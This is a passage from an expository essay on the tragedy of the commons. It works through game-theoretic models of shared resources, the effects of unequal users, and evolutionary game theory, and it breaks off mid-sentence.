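Ostrom's herders meet this condition easily. A herder who overgrazes gains 1 once and loses 10 every year afterwards, so he will hold back as long as *r* is below 10. Even a herder who valued next year's dollar at only ten cents would hold back. The ten players in Dawes's dollar game need far more patience. A player who defects gains $88 once and loses $20 in every later round, so *r* must be below about 0.23.

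The herders must also be able to see what the others do, and they must not know which year will be the last. If they knew, all of them would overgraze in that year. They would then have no reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

Overgrazing every year also remains an equilibrium. Bruns therefore describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a Stag Hunt, in which restraint depends on what the herders expect of one another. Dasgupta considers the threat in grim trigger credible because nobody gains by holding back alone once the others have begun to overgraze. Diekert disagrees and prefers a temporary punishment that no group of players would later want to abandon. Under grim trigger, the herders would all gain by forgiving the offender and starting again, so a herder who expected forgiveness would have little reason to fear the punishment.

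### Choosing how much to take

So far, each user has had only two choices. Now let *x* be one user's effort, measured in cattle, boats or hours, and let *X* be the total effort of all *n* users. Suppose each unit of effort brings in *A* − *X* after costs, so that the return falls as total effort rises. A user's payoff is then

*x*(*A* − *X*).

If the others' efforts add up to *Y*, a user's payoff from effort *x* is *x*(*A* − *Y* − *x*), which is highest at *x* = (*A* − *Y*)/2. This best effort falls as *Y* rises, so no level of effort is dominant. With *n* identical users, *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* at the equilibrium, so *x* = *A*/(*n* + 1).

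Suppose there are ten users and *A* is 110. Without an agreement, each user puts in 10 units, so total effort, *X*, is 100. Each unit brings in 10, so each user's payoff is 100. The group's total payoff, *X*(*A* − *X*), is highest when *X* is half of *A*, or 55. If each user put in 5.5 units, each would get 302.5, about three times the payoff for little more than half the effort.

This is a simple case of a general model of identical herdsmen in Dasgupta's 2005 paper. In that model, the equilibrium herd is always larger than the best herd but smaller than the herd that would reduce profits to zero. Here, profits would reach zero at a total of 110. At the best total, one more unit of effort by any user would reduce the other nine users' combined profit by 49.5. Dasgupta shows that charging users this amount for each unit of effort, and sharing the proceeds equally among them, would lead them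 to choose the best total.

Dawes's pasture is the same game in different units. With *X* bulls on it, each weighs 100(20 − *X*) pounds, so *A* is 20 and the combined weight is greatest with ten bulls. If each owner could keep any number of bulls, including fractions, they would keep about 18.2 in all, close to the 18 or 19 they end up with when each can add only one.

Whether such a pasture is a prisoner's dilemma can depend on which choices the model allows. If each of the ten users must put in either 5.5 or 10 units, a user who alone chooses 10 gets 505, compared with 302.5 if all choose 5.5. If all choose 10, each gets 100, and a user who alone chose 5.5 would get only 79.75. Choosing 10 is better whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the higher option from 10 to 11 turns the game into Chicken. If everyone chooses 11, nobody gets anything, but a user who alone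 chose 5.5 would get 30.25. The payoffs are then in exactly the same proportions as those of Dawes's ten bulls.

The effort game also illustrates Dasgupta's point about costs. Suppose a unit of effort costs 90 and brings in 200 − *X* before that cost is subtracted, so *A* is still 110. The ten users stop at 100, only halfway to the point where the resource yields nothing. If better equipment cuts the cost to 35, *A* rises to 165 and total effort to 150. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a resource that changes over time. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone extracts something, but never enough to destroy the resource.

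Concern for the group reduces overuse but does not eliminate it. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proves that the total effort that is best for the group is never an equilibrium, however much weight the players give to the group's total payoff alongside their own. Near that level, a small increase in effort barely affects the group's payoff, so the private gain still makes it worthwhile for a user to add effort. But the remaining loss can be small. If each of the ten users valued the group's total payoff as highly as their own, total effort would fall from 100 to about 71, and they would receive 92 percent of the best possible payoff.

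Users who are patient enough can also sustain the best total in this game if it is repeated. When the other nine keep to 5.5 units each, a user who breaks the agreement does best with 30.25 units, which brings in about 915 that year instead of 302.5. Under grim trigger, that user then gets only 100 a year. The yearly loss of 202.5 outweighs the one-time gain of about 613 only if the discount rate is below about 0.33. For *n* identical users, the limit is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)², which is 0.89 for two users but only 0.04 for a hundred. Dasgupta likewise finds that cooperation needs more patience in larger groups, and names rapid population growth as one reason why village commons have deteriorated.

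These calculations assume that the resource is equally productive every year, however much the users have taken. A fish stock may not recover so quickly. Diekert describes a fishery in which the stock carries over from one period to the next and two identical fleets face the same costs and prices. Without a binding agreement, they fish until neither makes a profit. In the effort game, by contrast, two users acting separately would still receive eight-ninths of the best possible payoff.

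## Rational users who differ from one another

In 2011, the United States emitted about 19 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, compared with 8 in China and 2 in India. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, uses these figures to show how much users of the atmosphere differ. Demand for fish is also uneven. In 2009, a reported 27.2 million tonnes of wild-caught seafood went to uses other than human food, mostly fishmeal and fish oil, about six times as much as people in the United States ate directly. Users can also differ only in position, as on the Thambesi irrigation system in Nepal. Farmers near the head of the canal grew water-intensive rice before the monsoon, which left those at the tail without enough water for their crops.

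When users differ in some trait, many different groups can have the same average for that trait. Whether those groups use the resource in the same way depends on which trait it is.

### Unequal herds

Dawes's pasture just supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, and each further bull takes 100 pounds off every animal. An owner of *h* of the ten bulls has 1,000*h* pounds before adding another and 900(*h* + 1) pounds afterwards, so the gain is

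900 − 100*h*.

With ten equal owners, *h* is 1 and each would gain 800 pounds by adding a bull. If one owner instead has nine of the ten bulls and a neighbour has the other, the neighbour still gains 800 pounds by adding a bull. The large owner gains nothing by adding one, because the new bull's 900 pounds only make up for the 100 pounds that each of his other nine loses. If the neighbour adds a bull, the large owner loses 900 pounds.

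Mancur Olson expected this pattern in many groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a small group with very unequal members is the most likely to obtain a collective good, because one member may gain enough from it to provide it alone. The others then benefit without contributing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Restraint on a pasture is a good of this kind, since every owner's cattle can eat the grass that one owner's cattle leave.

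Olson and Zeckhauser applied the argument to NATO. A country twice as large as its ally, and otherwise similar, benefits twice as much from each unit of common defence, so it has reason to keep paying after the ally stops. In 1960 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, the United Kingdom 7.0 percent, Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The ranking fits the theory, but countries also arm for reasons of their own. Portugal spent 7.7 percent because, as Zeckhauser notes, it still had colonies to control. His other example, the oil exporters' group OPEC, is closer to a commons. When its members cut production to keep the price up, Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

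On the bull pasture, the large owner's restraint does not last if both owners can keep as many bulls as they like. While he has nine, the neighbour does best with five or six. But once the neighbour has five, the large owner does better with seven or eight than with nine, so he sells some. They stop adjusting when each has six or seven, with thirteen or fourteen bulls between them. Their herds end up about equal because the owners differed only in how many bulls they started with. An unequal start has a lasting effect only if something keeps the herds unequal, such as a lack of money to buy stock or a rule about how many bulls each owner may graze.

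### Unequal shares of the damage

In Dawes's dollar game, defecting earns a player an extra $100 and does $120 of damage, which ten players share equally. The defector bears $12 of the damage, for a net gain of $88. If one player operates on ten times the scale, defecting earns $1,000 and does $1,200 of damage, of which that player bears $120, for a net gain of $880. Defection therefore remains dominant when the gain and the damage grow in proportion.

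It does change which outcome the large player prefers for the group. All ten players defect, which causes $2,280 in damage, or $228 per player. Compared with universal cooperation, this leaves the large player $772 better off and each of the other nine $128 worse off, so only those nine would prefer that everyone cooperate.

Shares of the damage can also differ. Let every player gain $100 by defecting, as before, and let one player bear a fraction *s* of all the damage. For that player, defecting is worth

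100 − 120*s*

dollars more than cooperating, which is positive unless *s* is above five-sixths. If all ten defect, the damage is $1,200, so the player is worse off than under universal cooperation only if 1,200*s* is more than 100, or *s* is above one-twelfth. The game has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma for this player only when *s* lies between one-twelfth and five-sixths. An equal share of one-tenth is barely inside that range.

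Under Lloyd's rule, each of the herdsmen with four animals bears 8 percent of the damage, and their neighbour with fourteen bears 28 percent. If ten players with these shares played the dollar game, they would all defect. Each of the nine small players would end up with $24, which is more than the $20 from universal cooperation, and the large player would lose $216. Their average payoff would be zero, as it is with equal shares. A calculation for the average player would therefore correctly predict both the behaviour and the total loss. It would wrongly suggest that everyone would welcome a ban on defecting, since the nine small players would vote against one unless the large player paid each of them more than $4.

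A player who bore 90 percent of the damage would not defect, because defecting would earn that player $100 and cost them $108. The other nine would still defect, which would cost that player $972.

### Unequal costs

If users differ in the cost of their effort, the average can be enough to predict how heavily they use the resource. In the effort game, let *A* − *X* now be what a unit of effort brings in before costs, where *X* is everyone's total effort, and let a user pay *q* for each unit. The user's payoff from effort *x* is *x*(*A* − *q* − *X*), and the best choice satisfies

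*x* = *A* − *q* − *X*.

For a given total, a user whose cost is higher by 1 puts in exactly 1 unit less effort. Adding up the equation for all *n* users gives

*X* = (*nA* − *Q*)/(*n* + 1),

where *Q* is the sum of their costs. Only the sum appears in the formula, so two groups of the same size with the same average cost put the same pressure on the resource.

In the table, *A* is 110, there are ten users and the average cost is always 11.

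| Cost of a unit of effort | Effort of each cheaper user | Effort of each costlier user | Total effort | Group's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pay 11 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 810 |
| Five pay 7, five pay 15 | 13 | 5 | 90 | 970 |
| Five pay 1, five pay 21 | 18.2 | 0 | 90.8 | 1,650 |

Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Independent of the Distribution of Agents' Characteristics?*, give several examples of equilibria that stay the same however a trait is spread among the players, and a general theorem that characterises them. In one example, firms sell the same product and choose how much to make, which is the effort game in another setting. Cowan (2023), in *Welfare-Increasing Monopolization*, derives the result for firms in the same way, by adding up the conditions for each firm's best output. The result holds even if the price does not fall in a straight line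 as output rises, but the number of active firms must not change.

The last row of the table shows why. The formula still gives a total of 90, but only by assigning −1 unit of effort to each user who pays 21. Nobody can put in negative effort, so these five users stay out and the other five settle on a total of 90.8. The error is larger if nine users pay nothing and the tenth pays 110. The average cost is again 11, but the tenth user stays out and total effort is 99. In both cases, using the average user underestimates total effort because the formula subtracts effort for users who stay out.

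The result can also fail while everyone stays active. This can happen if each extra unit of effort costs a user more than the last, so that effort *x* costs *bx*²/2, and users differ in *b*. A user's best effort is then (*A* − *X*)/(1 + *b*). With ten users for whom *b* is 1, total effort is about 91.7. If *b* is instead 0 for five users and 2 for the other five, its average is still 1, but total effort is about 95.7. The differences no longer cancel out because cutting *b* from 1 to 0 raises a user's effort more than increasing it from 1 to 2 lowers it.

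Even when the average cost predicts the total, it does not predict who gains or by how much. The group with costs of 7 and 15 earns 970, compared with 810 for the group of equals, because the users with lower costs do more of the fishing. A unit of effort therefore costs the mixed group 9.2 on average instead of 11. Cowan's formula for this saving is the variance of the costs divided by the gap between the price and the users' average cost, which here gives 16/9, or about 1.8.

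The best plan for the group changes as well. If all ten users pay 11, the best total is 49.5 units, and the group's payoff doesn't depend on who supplies them. If five pay 7 and five pay 15, the best plan is for the cheaper five to put in 51.5 units and the others to stop. Similarly, in Cowan's main example, a rise in the wholesale price drives four inefficient retailers out of five from the market. Society gains even though total sales fall by 29 percent, because the remaining retailer's costs are so much lower.

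### Agreeing on a limit

Differences between users can prevent an agreement that would benefit the group. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, describe Johnson and Libecap's 1982 study of the Texas shrimp fishery. The shrimpers differed in skill, and all of them suffered from overfishing. Johnson and Libecap assumed that setting a separate quota for each boat would require too much information and that the shrimpers could not arrange payments among themselves, which left only equal quotas. An equal quota brings every shrimper the same gain, but the skilled ones give up a larger catch. The best shrimpers may therefore do better with no limit.

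The same thing happens in the effort game when five users pay 1 per unit of effort and five pay 21. Without an agreement, each low-cost user earns 330. Under an equal quota for all ten, a low-cost user could earn at most 297, at a quota of 5.45 units, so the low-cost users would oppose every equal quota. Yet a quota of 5.45 would raise the group's total payoff from 1,650 to about 2,425, and each high-cost user would earn 188 instead of nothing. If each high-cost user then paid 40 to a different low-cost user, all ten would be better off than without an agreement. Equal quotas fail here because no such payments are made, as Johnson and Libecap assumed.

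Zeckhauser makes a related point with two imaginary pastures. On the first, four farmers have four sheep each, but the grass can feed only twelve. Each farmer cuts back to three, because nobody can justify keeping more than the others. On the second, one farmer has three ordinary sheep, another has six, a third has a larger and more productive breed, and the fourth has an elephant that eats over half the daily growth of grass and earns its owner a great deal from rides. Each farmer proposes a rule that favours his own animals, so they never agree and the pasture collapses.

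That ending doesn't necessarily follow, since the elephant's owner might pay the others to cut back. But it resembles the dispute over emissions, in which the United States and China could each defend the measure that suited it. In 2011 the United States emitted two and a half times as much per person as China, while China emitted four times as much per dollar of national income.

Differences can also give users something to trade. The farmers at the tail of the Thambesi system had little reason to help maintain canals that brought them so little water. In a bargaining model of the system by Elinor Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner, both groups gain if the farmers at the head use less water and those at the tail supply more labour in return.

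### Unequal fishing capacity

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan test Olson's claim with their own model of two fishers. Each has a fixed fishing capacity (boats and labour) and can use any part of it in each of two seasons. The initial stock is *F*. Each unit of capacity used catches one unit of fish, unless the total used exceeds the stock, in which case the fishers divide the stock in proportion to the capacity each has used. Any fish left after the first season multiply by *G* before the second. The fishers' combined capacity, *E*, is at least *GF*, so they can catch the whole stock even after it has grown.

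In the second season, neither has a reason to hold back, so both fish at full capacity and divide the stock in proportion to what each owns. The best plan for the pair is therefore to catch nothing in the first season and everything in the second.

Whether they follow it depends on the size of each fisher's share. Consider a fisher who owns a fraction *s* of the total capacity and expects the other to wait. He can catch a fish now, or leave it and later catch a fraction *s* of the *G* fish that replace it. He waits if *sG* is at least 1, so he must own at least 1/*G* of the total capacity. Full conservation is an equilibrium only if both fishers meet this condition. With two equal fishers, the stock must at least double between seasons. With *n* equal fishers, it must multiply by at least *n*, which Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan admit may seem "worrisomely high".

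The average fisher, who owns 1/*n* of the capacity, is willing to wait whenever *G* is at least *n*. When fishers are unequal, this is not enough to make conservation possible, because the one with the smallest share must also be willing to wait.

In the following example, *F* is 100, *G* is 4 and *E* is 400. When there is more than one equilibrium, the table gives the one with the largest total catch.

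| Smaller fisher's share of capacity | First season | Smaller fisher's catch over both seasons | Larger fisher's catch over both seasons | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both wait | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 25% | Both wait | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 20% | Both fish | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 15% | Only the smaller fishes | 84 | 136 | 220 |
| 5% | Only the smaller fishes | 36 | 304 | 340 |

At 20 percent, the smaller fisher has a capacity of 80. If both wait, he catches 80 in the second season. If he alone fishes in the first season, he catches 80 then and another 16 in the second, after the remaining 20 fish grow to 80. So he fishes. The larger fisher would then get only 64 by waiting but 80 by joining in, so he fishes too, and they exhaust the stock in the first season.

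At 15 percent, the smaller fisher catches only 60 fish in the first season, and the other 40 grow to 160. The larger fisher gets 136 of these, compared with 85 if he had also fished in the first season, so he waits even though his rival does not. He does better by waiting whenever the smaller fisher's capacity is below *F*(*G* − 1)/*G*, which is 75 here.

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe the relation between inequality and efficiency as U-shaped. The total catch can be at its maximum when the fishers are fairly equal. It falls as they become less equal, then rises again as one of them comes to own nearly all the capacity. A fisher who owned all of it would be in the same position as the owner of Lloyd's enclosed field. In the example, moving 5 percent of the total capacity from a fisher who owns 20 percent to his larger rival makes both better off.

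Olson was therefore right that the larger fisher holds back in a very unequal pair. The fisher with 15 percent of the capacity gets 38 percent of the fish because the other one waits. But making a fairly equal group more unequal can lead it to conserve less. The field studies that Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan review have repeatedly found that inequality may harm collective action, which fits the falling side of the U.

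Equality does not guarantee conservation either. If two equal fishers both wait, each catches 200, and if both fish immediately, each catches 50. If only one waits, he catches nothing and the other catches 100. This is an assurance game, so each will fish immediately if he expects the other to.

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also let the fishers earn a living elsewhere, which generally makes conservation less likely. Which fisher fails to conserve depends on how outside earnings grow with wealth. If they grow more slowly as wealth increases, it is the poorer fisher. If they grow faster as wealth increases, the richer fisher prefers to leave, while the poorer one would conserve if the richer one did. This second case is much like that of Ostrom's villagers and the trawlers that could move along the coast.

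The model leaves out punishment because the fishery ends after two seasons. It also assumes that a fish next season is worth as much as a fish today. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan think it reasonable to assume that poor fishers are more impatient than rich ones. If so, poor fishers need an even larger share of the capacity before they will wait.

### Unequal fishing costs

Capacity is free to use in that model. When fishing is costly and the stock carries over from year to year, a difference in costs can protect the fish. Diekert sets out the argument using mathematician Colin Clark's standard fishery model, in which two identical fleets fish until neither makes a profit.

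Fish are harder to catch when there are fewer of them, so each fleet has a break-even stock below which it loses money. Suppose this is 30,000 tonnes for an efficient fleet and 60,000 for a less efficient one. Together they fish the stock down to 60,000 tonnes, where the less efficient fleet stops making a profit and leaves. The efficient fleet doesn't fish the stock down further towards 30,000, because that would reduce its own profit. It also can't let the stock grow above 60,000, because its rival would come back. It therefore holds the stock at 60,000 tonnes and earns a profit on its catch, though less than it would earn if its rival could not return.

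With three or more unequal fleets, the less efficient ones leave in turn until only the most efficient remains, and the second most efficient limits the profit of the one that stays. The average cost is then a poor predictor of the final stock. Three fleets with break-even stocks of 50,000 tonnes each will fish the stock down to 50,000. If the break-even stocks are 30,000, 40,000 and 80,000, the average is the same but the stock ends at 40,000. If they are 30,000, 60,000 and 60,000, it ends at 60,000. The profit shrinks as the number of fleets with different costs grows, but according to Diekert it disappears only when there are infinitely many.

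The average cost matters in the effort game because each user stops while a unit of effort still brings in more than it costs. He knows that more effort would lower the return on all his units. Everyone's cost therefore affects the total effort. In Clark's fishery, a fleet that can make a profit at the current stock keeps fishing, since any fish it spares will go to its rivals. The stock falls until only one fleet can profit, and from then on only the costs of that fleet and the last one to drop out matter.

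### Recent models with equal players

Two papers from 2026 still rely on equal players for some of their main results. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* describes several populations that draw on one resource. One population has a policy that rewards restraint when the resource runs low. In each of the others, called greedy, a leader sets an extraction rate and receives that rate times the resource level. The main theorem establishes a single equilibrium in which all the greedy populations choose the same rate. In a special case, that rate is a constant divided by one more than the number of greedy populations, just as each user's effort is *A*/(*n* + 1) in the effort game with identical users. The paper leaves populations of different sizes to future work.

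In the model, if the responsible population rewards restraint strongly enough, each greedy population does best to take whatever the others leave of a fixed total. Any division of that total is then an equilibrium, and the resource settles at the same level whether the greedy populations split the total equally or one takes nearly all of it.

Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study computer users who send jobs to shared servers of different speeds. Users crowd onto the fast servers because each counts only the delay to his own jobs. Kishor and Niyogi prove that this crowding occurs even if some users send far more jobs than others. However, they assume equal users when they derive a formula for the equilibrium and when they prove that selfish choices can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible allocation. The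 assumption does not weaken that proof, because examples with equal users are enough to rule out a limit.

The assumption matters more for Kishor and Niyogi's remedy, a penalty that makes the fast servers less attractive. They prove that the penalty moves work towards the slower servers when users are equal. When some users send more jobs than others, each user weighs the servers differently, and Kishor and Niyogi acknowledge that their conditions no longer directly show which servers would gain or lose work.

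## What evolutionary game theory assumes about its players

A population can be homogeneous because its members all have the same payoffs or because they all currently behave the same way. Modellers also assume, for simplicity, that the resource never changes, and so neither does the payoff for each choice. Kareva and colleagues doubt classical results for "largely homogeneous" populations, but it is hard to judge that doubt without knowing which of these assumptions a result uses. Evolutionary game theorists have relaxed all three assumptions.

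### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types, each with its own strategy, and the number of individuals of type *i* grows at a rate equal to that type's payoff, πᵢ. If *x*ᵢ is the type's share of the population and φ is the average payoff, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(πᵢ − φ).

This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. Only differences in payoff matter. If everyone's payoff falls by the same amount, φ falls by that amount too, and the shares change exactly as before. With two strategies, and *x* as the share of cooperators, the equation becomes

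d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

Now let a very large population play Dawes's game in random groups of *n*. Defecting earns an individual *a* = *d* − (*d* + 1)/*n* more than cooperating, whatever the rest of the group does, so

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax*(1 − *x*).

The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks at the constant rate *a*, and the share of cooperators falls along a logistic curve. If it starts at *x*₀, then

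*x*(*t*) = 1/[1 + ((1 − *x*₀)/*x*₀)e^(*at*)].

In the dollar game, *a* is $88. Suppose that this $88 gives defectors a growth advantage of 0.1 per generation, and that 99 percent of the population cooperates at first. Cooperators fall to half the population after about 46 generations and to 1 percent after another 46. The average payoff is $20 times *x*, so it drops from $19.80 to 20 cents. In the equation, *x* never reaches zero, but in a finite population the last cooperator eventually dies.

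Other prisoner's dilemmas give a slightly different curve. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. The advantage of defecting is then 1 + *x*, which rises from about 1 when almost nobody cooperates to about 2 when nearly everyone does, and cooperators still die out.

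Evolution can also produce overuse that a rational player would avoid. Suppose two individuals make up the whole population, and defecting gains the defector 0.5 but causes a loss of 1.5 that the two share equally. A lone defector ends up 0.25 worse off than if both had cooperated, so a rational player would cooperate. But the cooperator ends up 0.75 worse off, and selection favours the defector because it does better than the cooperator. When an entire population shares one commons equally, everyone bears the same damage, so the damage doesn't affect who does better, and defectors spread whenever *d* is positive.

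### Evolutionarily stable strategies

An evolutionarily stable strategy, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define it in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, is one that no mutant strategy can outperform once the whole population uses it. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, states the condition formally. Let *E*(*J*, *I*) be the payoff of strategy *J* against strategy *I*. Then *I* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *J*, either

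*E*(*J*, *I*) < *E*(*I*, *I*),

or the two are equal and *E*(*J*, *J*) < *E*(*I*, *J*). A rare mutant mostly meets residents, so its payoff against them comes first. If it does equally well against them, the rare meetings between mutants decide the matter.

Defection passes this test in the dollar game. If nine players defect, the tenth gets nothing by defecting and loses $88 by cooperating. Cooperation fails the test, because a lone defector among cooperators gets $108 instead of the $20 they would get by cooperating.

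A stable population can also contain both strategies. Take the two fleets on a lake, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, S and P, and imagine a large population of such fleets that meet in random pairs and copy whichever strategy is earning more. If a share *x* of them hold back, restraint earns 2 + *x* and overfishing earns 4*x*, so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*x*).

The population settles with two-thirds of the fleets holding back, so the replicator equation already describes a mixed population. Although the fleets behave differently, each has an expected payoff of 8/3, which is also the population average.

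### What the classical results need

Evolutionary game theory usually assumes that all players share a single payoff function, so an individual's payoff depends on its own strategy and the strategies of the others, but not on who it is. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2018) notes that single-population replicator models apply only to interchangeable players.

The test for evolutionary stability also assumes that everyone except the newcomer plays the same strategy. It doesn't show what happens if several kinds of newcomer arrive together, or if the population was never uniform.

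Finally, the payoffs in the table stay the same however long the game goes on, as if overuse never depleted the resource.

Cooperators decline in Dawes's game even when the population is not uniform, because defection has the same advantage in any mix. The players don't need equal payoffs either. If individuals inherit only their strategy, and chance decides who is large or small, cooperators decline as long as defecting gives each kind of player a higher payoff than cooperating. The payoffs can also change, provided defecting keeps this advantage. The balance on the lakes, where two-thirds of fleets hold back, depends on more assumptions, because a different payoff for some fleets or a change in the fish stock could shift it.

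### Players in different roles

Biologists began to study unequal contests soon after they defined evolutionary stability. They usually model these contests with a conditional strategy, such as "fight if you own the territory, retreat if you are the intruder". Every individual can carry the same rule, but how an individual acts depends on its role.

*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, a reprint of a 1980 paper) showed that if opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must prescribe a definite action in each role rather than a random choice. Geritz proves the closely related result that a conditional strategy is stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who switches alone does worse.

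Choosing at random in both roles is not a stable strategy. If residents do this in equilibrium, a mutant that differs from them only when it is the visitor does as well against residents as they do against one another. When two mutants meet, the one at home still behaves like a resident, so the visitor does no worse than it would against a resident, and nothing selects against the mutant.

Roles can change the outcome even if they don't affect the payoffs. Suppose one fleet on each lake is local and the other is visiting. The rule "overfish at home, hold back when visiting" is stable, because a fleet that broke it would get 3 instead of 4 at home and 0 instead of 2 away. Half the fleets now hold back instead of two-thirds, but the average payoff rises from 8/3 to 3 because the two fleets on a lake never both overfish. Without roles, they do so in one meeting out of nine and destroy the stock.

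The opposite rule, under which the visitor overfishes, is just as stable. Geritz gives a possible natural example, a social spider described by Maynard Smith. A spider driven from its hole darts into another spider's web, and the owner leaves to find a web of its own.

These results hold only if both players know their roles. Geritz's derivation also assumes that an individual is equally likely to be in either role, which Geritz points out is rarely true of strength, since a strong animal will usually meet weaker ones. Roles do not produce cooperation in Dawes's game, because each player does better by defecting in every role. The assumption that roles are not inherited is a larger problem for applying these results to a mixed commons. A fleet that is local in one encounter can be the visitor in the next, but the offspring of a heavy consumer may all be heavy consumers.

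Temporary differences can still reverse a prediction. In *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, De Jaegher (2019) pairs a strong player with a weak one and assigns the roles afresh each time. Each player can give up some payoff to contribute to a public good, and the strong player gains more by contributing. Harsher conditions raise the value of the second contribution and lower the value of the first.

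If the players are nearly equal, harsher conditions can make joint cooperation stable when contributing requires a large sacrifice, and can undermine it when contributing requires a small one. If they are very unequal, the strong player may at first contribute alone, as Olson expected. Harsher conditions then lead the strong player to stop when the sacrifice is large, but lead the weak player to join in when it is small. For such unequal players, a model of two average players would predict the opposite effect whether the sacrifice is large or small.

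### When averaging the payoffs works

McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, asked when a population of unequal players behaves like a population of equal ones. They put players on a large network where each has *k* neighbours, and let payoffs depend on the player's location. They proved that if selection is weak, meaning the game only slightly affects reproduction or imitation, the population behaves approximately as if everyone had the average payoff table.

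In one game, a cooperator at location *i* pays a cost *c*ᵢ to give a neighbour a benefit *b*ᵢ. If players imitate successful neighbours, cooperation is expected to spread when the average benefit divided by the average cost exceeds *k* + 2. Variation around those averages makes no difference. The result also holds when the players themselves differ permanently, provided they copy only strategies and keep their own abilities.

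The individuals can even be in different kinds of game. McAvoy and Hauert consider drivers who each gain 5 if someone clears a snowdrift. By clearing it alone, half would lose about 2.6 and half about 5.4. The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken for the first half and as in a prisoner's dilemma for the second. Under weak selection, the population behaves as if every driver lost the average of 4 and was playing Chicken. This no longer holds in simulations with stronger selection.

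Even under weak selection, the average must be an average of payoffs, which can differ from the payoff of an average player. In another version, the benefit is 4, half the drivers have a cost of 0.5 and half a cost of 5.5, and two cooperators divide the work so that both bear the same cost. Two drivers with the average cost of 3 would each bear a cost of 1.5 and get a payoff of 2.5. In the mixed population, the average payoff to two cooperators was 3.069 on one network and 2.961 on another. Both averages are higher than 2.5 because the driver with the lower cost does most of the work, and they differ from each other because the average also depends on which drivers are neighbors.

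When offspring inherit both their parent's ability and its strategy, McAvoy and Hauert treat each combination as a separate strategy. "Cooperate at low cost" and "cooperate at high cost" become two strategies in a larger game where everyone has the same payoff function. Ordinary evolutionary game theory can therefore describe a population with inherited differences without any averaging.

The larger game can behave in ways that the average would hide. In one model, where an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, a type of cooperator increases if its cost is below the population's average. Suppose 10 percent of individuals defect at no cost, 45 percent cooperate at a cost of 1 and 45 percent cooperate at a cost of 3. The average cost is 1.8, so the cooperators with a cost of 1 increase at first. As those with a cost of 3 disappear, the average falls below 1, so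 the remaining cooperators decline too and defectors eventually take over.

This method needs one equation fewer than the number of types, so it needs infinitely many equations if consumption can take any value in a range. Karev's Reduction theorem is designed to overcome this problem.

### When a uniform population splits

Some models start with a population in which everyone consumes the same amount and let mutation change that amount in small steps. The selection gradient shows whether selection favours slightly higher or slightly lower consumption. Evolution can lead the population to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point need not be stable.

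Killingback, Doebeli and Hauert's *Diversity of Cooperation in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2010) deals with such a case, in which a uniform population divides into high and low consumers. The condition for a split can be worked out for a simple commons. Let random groups of *n* share a resource. An individual who consumes *y* gains *b*(*y*), and each member of the group loses *L*(*X*), where *X* is the group's total consumption. If everyone consumes *x*, the selection gradient is

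*b*′(*x*) − *L*′(*nx*),

where *b*′ and *L*′ are the slopes of the two curves. The population approaches the point where this is zero, and then splits there, if

*L*″ < *b*″ < *nL*″,

where *b*″ and *L*″ measure how quickly the slopes increase. The private gain must accelerate faster than each individual's loss, so that being different pays, but not so fast that the population moves away from the point before reaching it. The range is empty when *n* is 1, so a sole user would never face this kind of split. In Dawes's game both curves are straight lines, and the gradient never reaches zero if defecting pays.

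Suppose ten individuals share the resource, each gains 8*y* + *y*² and each loses *X*²/2. The condition holds, since *L*″ is 1, *b*″ is 2 and *nL*″ is 10. Consumption per individual evolves towards 1 from above or below. But once everyone consumes 1, a mutant that consumes *y* gets (*y* − 1)²/2 more than the residents. Mutants that consume 0.8 or 1.2 both have an advantage of 0.02, so the population divides.

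Average consumption is 1 whether everyone consumes 1 or half the population consumes 0.8 and half 1.2, so the average alone doesn't reveal the split. But the split lowers the average payoff by 0.16, because some groups then contain many heavy consumers and the loss rises steeply with a group's total consumption.

Other averages can mislead in the same way. Doebeli and colleagues found a similar split in two-player games, between individuals who invest a lot in a shared good and individuals who invest little. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (2010) shows that the split can disappear if the game has either one or three players, with equal probability, even though the average group size is still two.

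Jaideep Joshi modelled consumers who move between patches of a growing resource and imitate successful individuals. When harvesting brings little benefit, all consumers avoid overusing their local patch because of what they would lose by moving. As the benefit rises, the population splits into "milkers", who consume slowly, and "killers", who exhaust a patch.

### When the resource responds

Overuse usually changes what further use is worth. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, combine the replicator equation with a growing stock. Let *B* be the amount of fish, *x* the share of users who fish with low effort *l*, and 1 − *x* the share who fish with high effort *h*. Then

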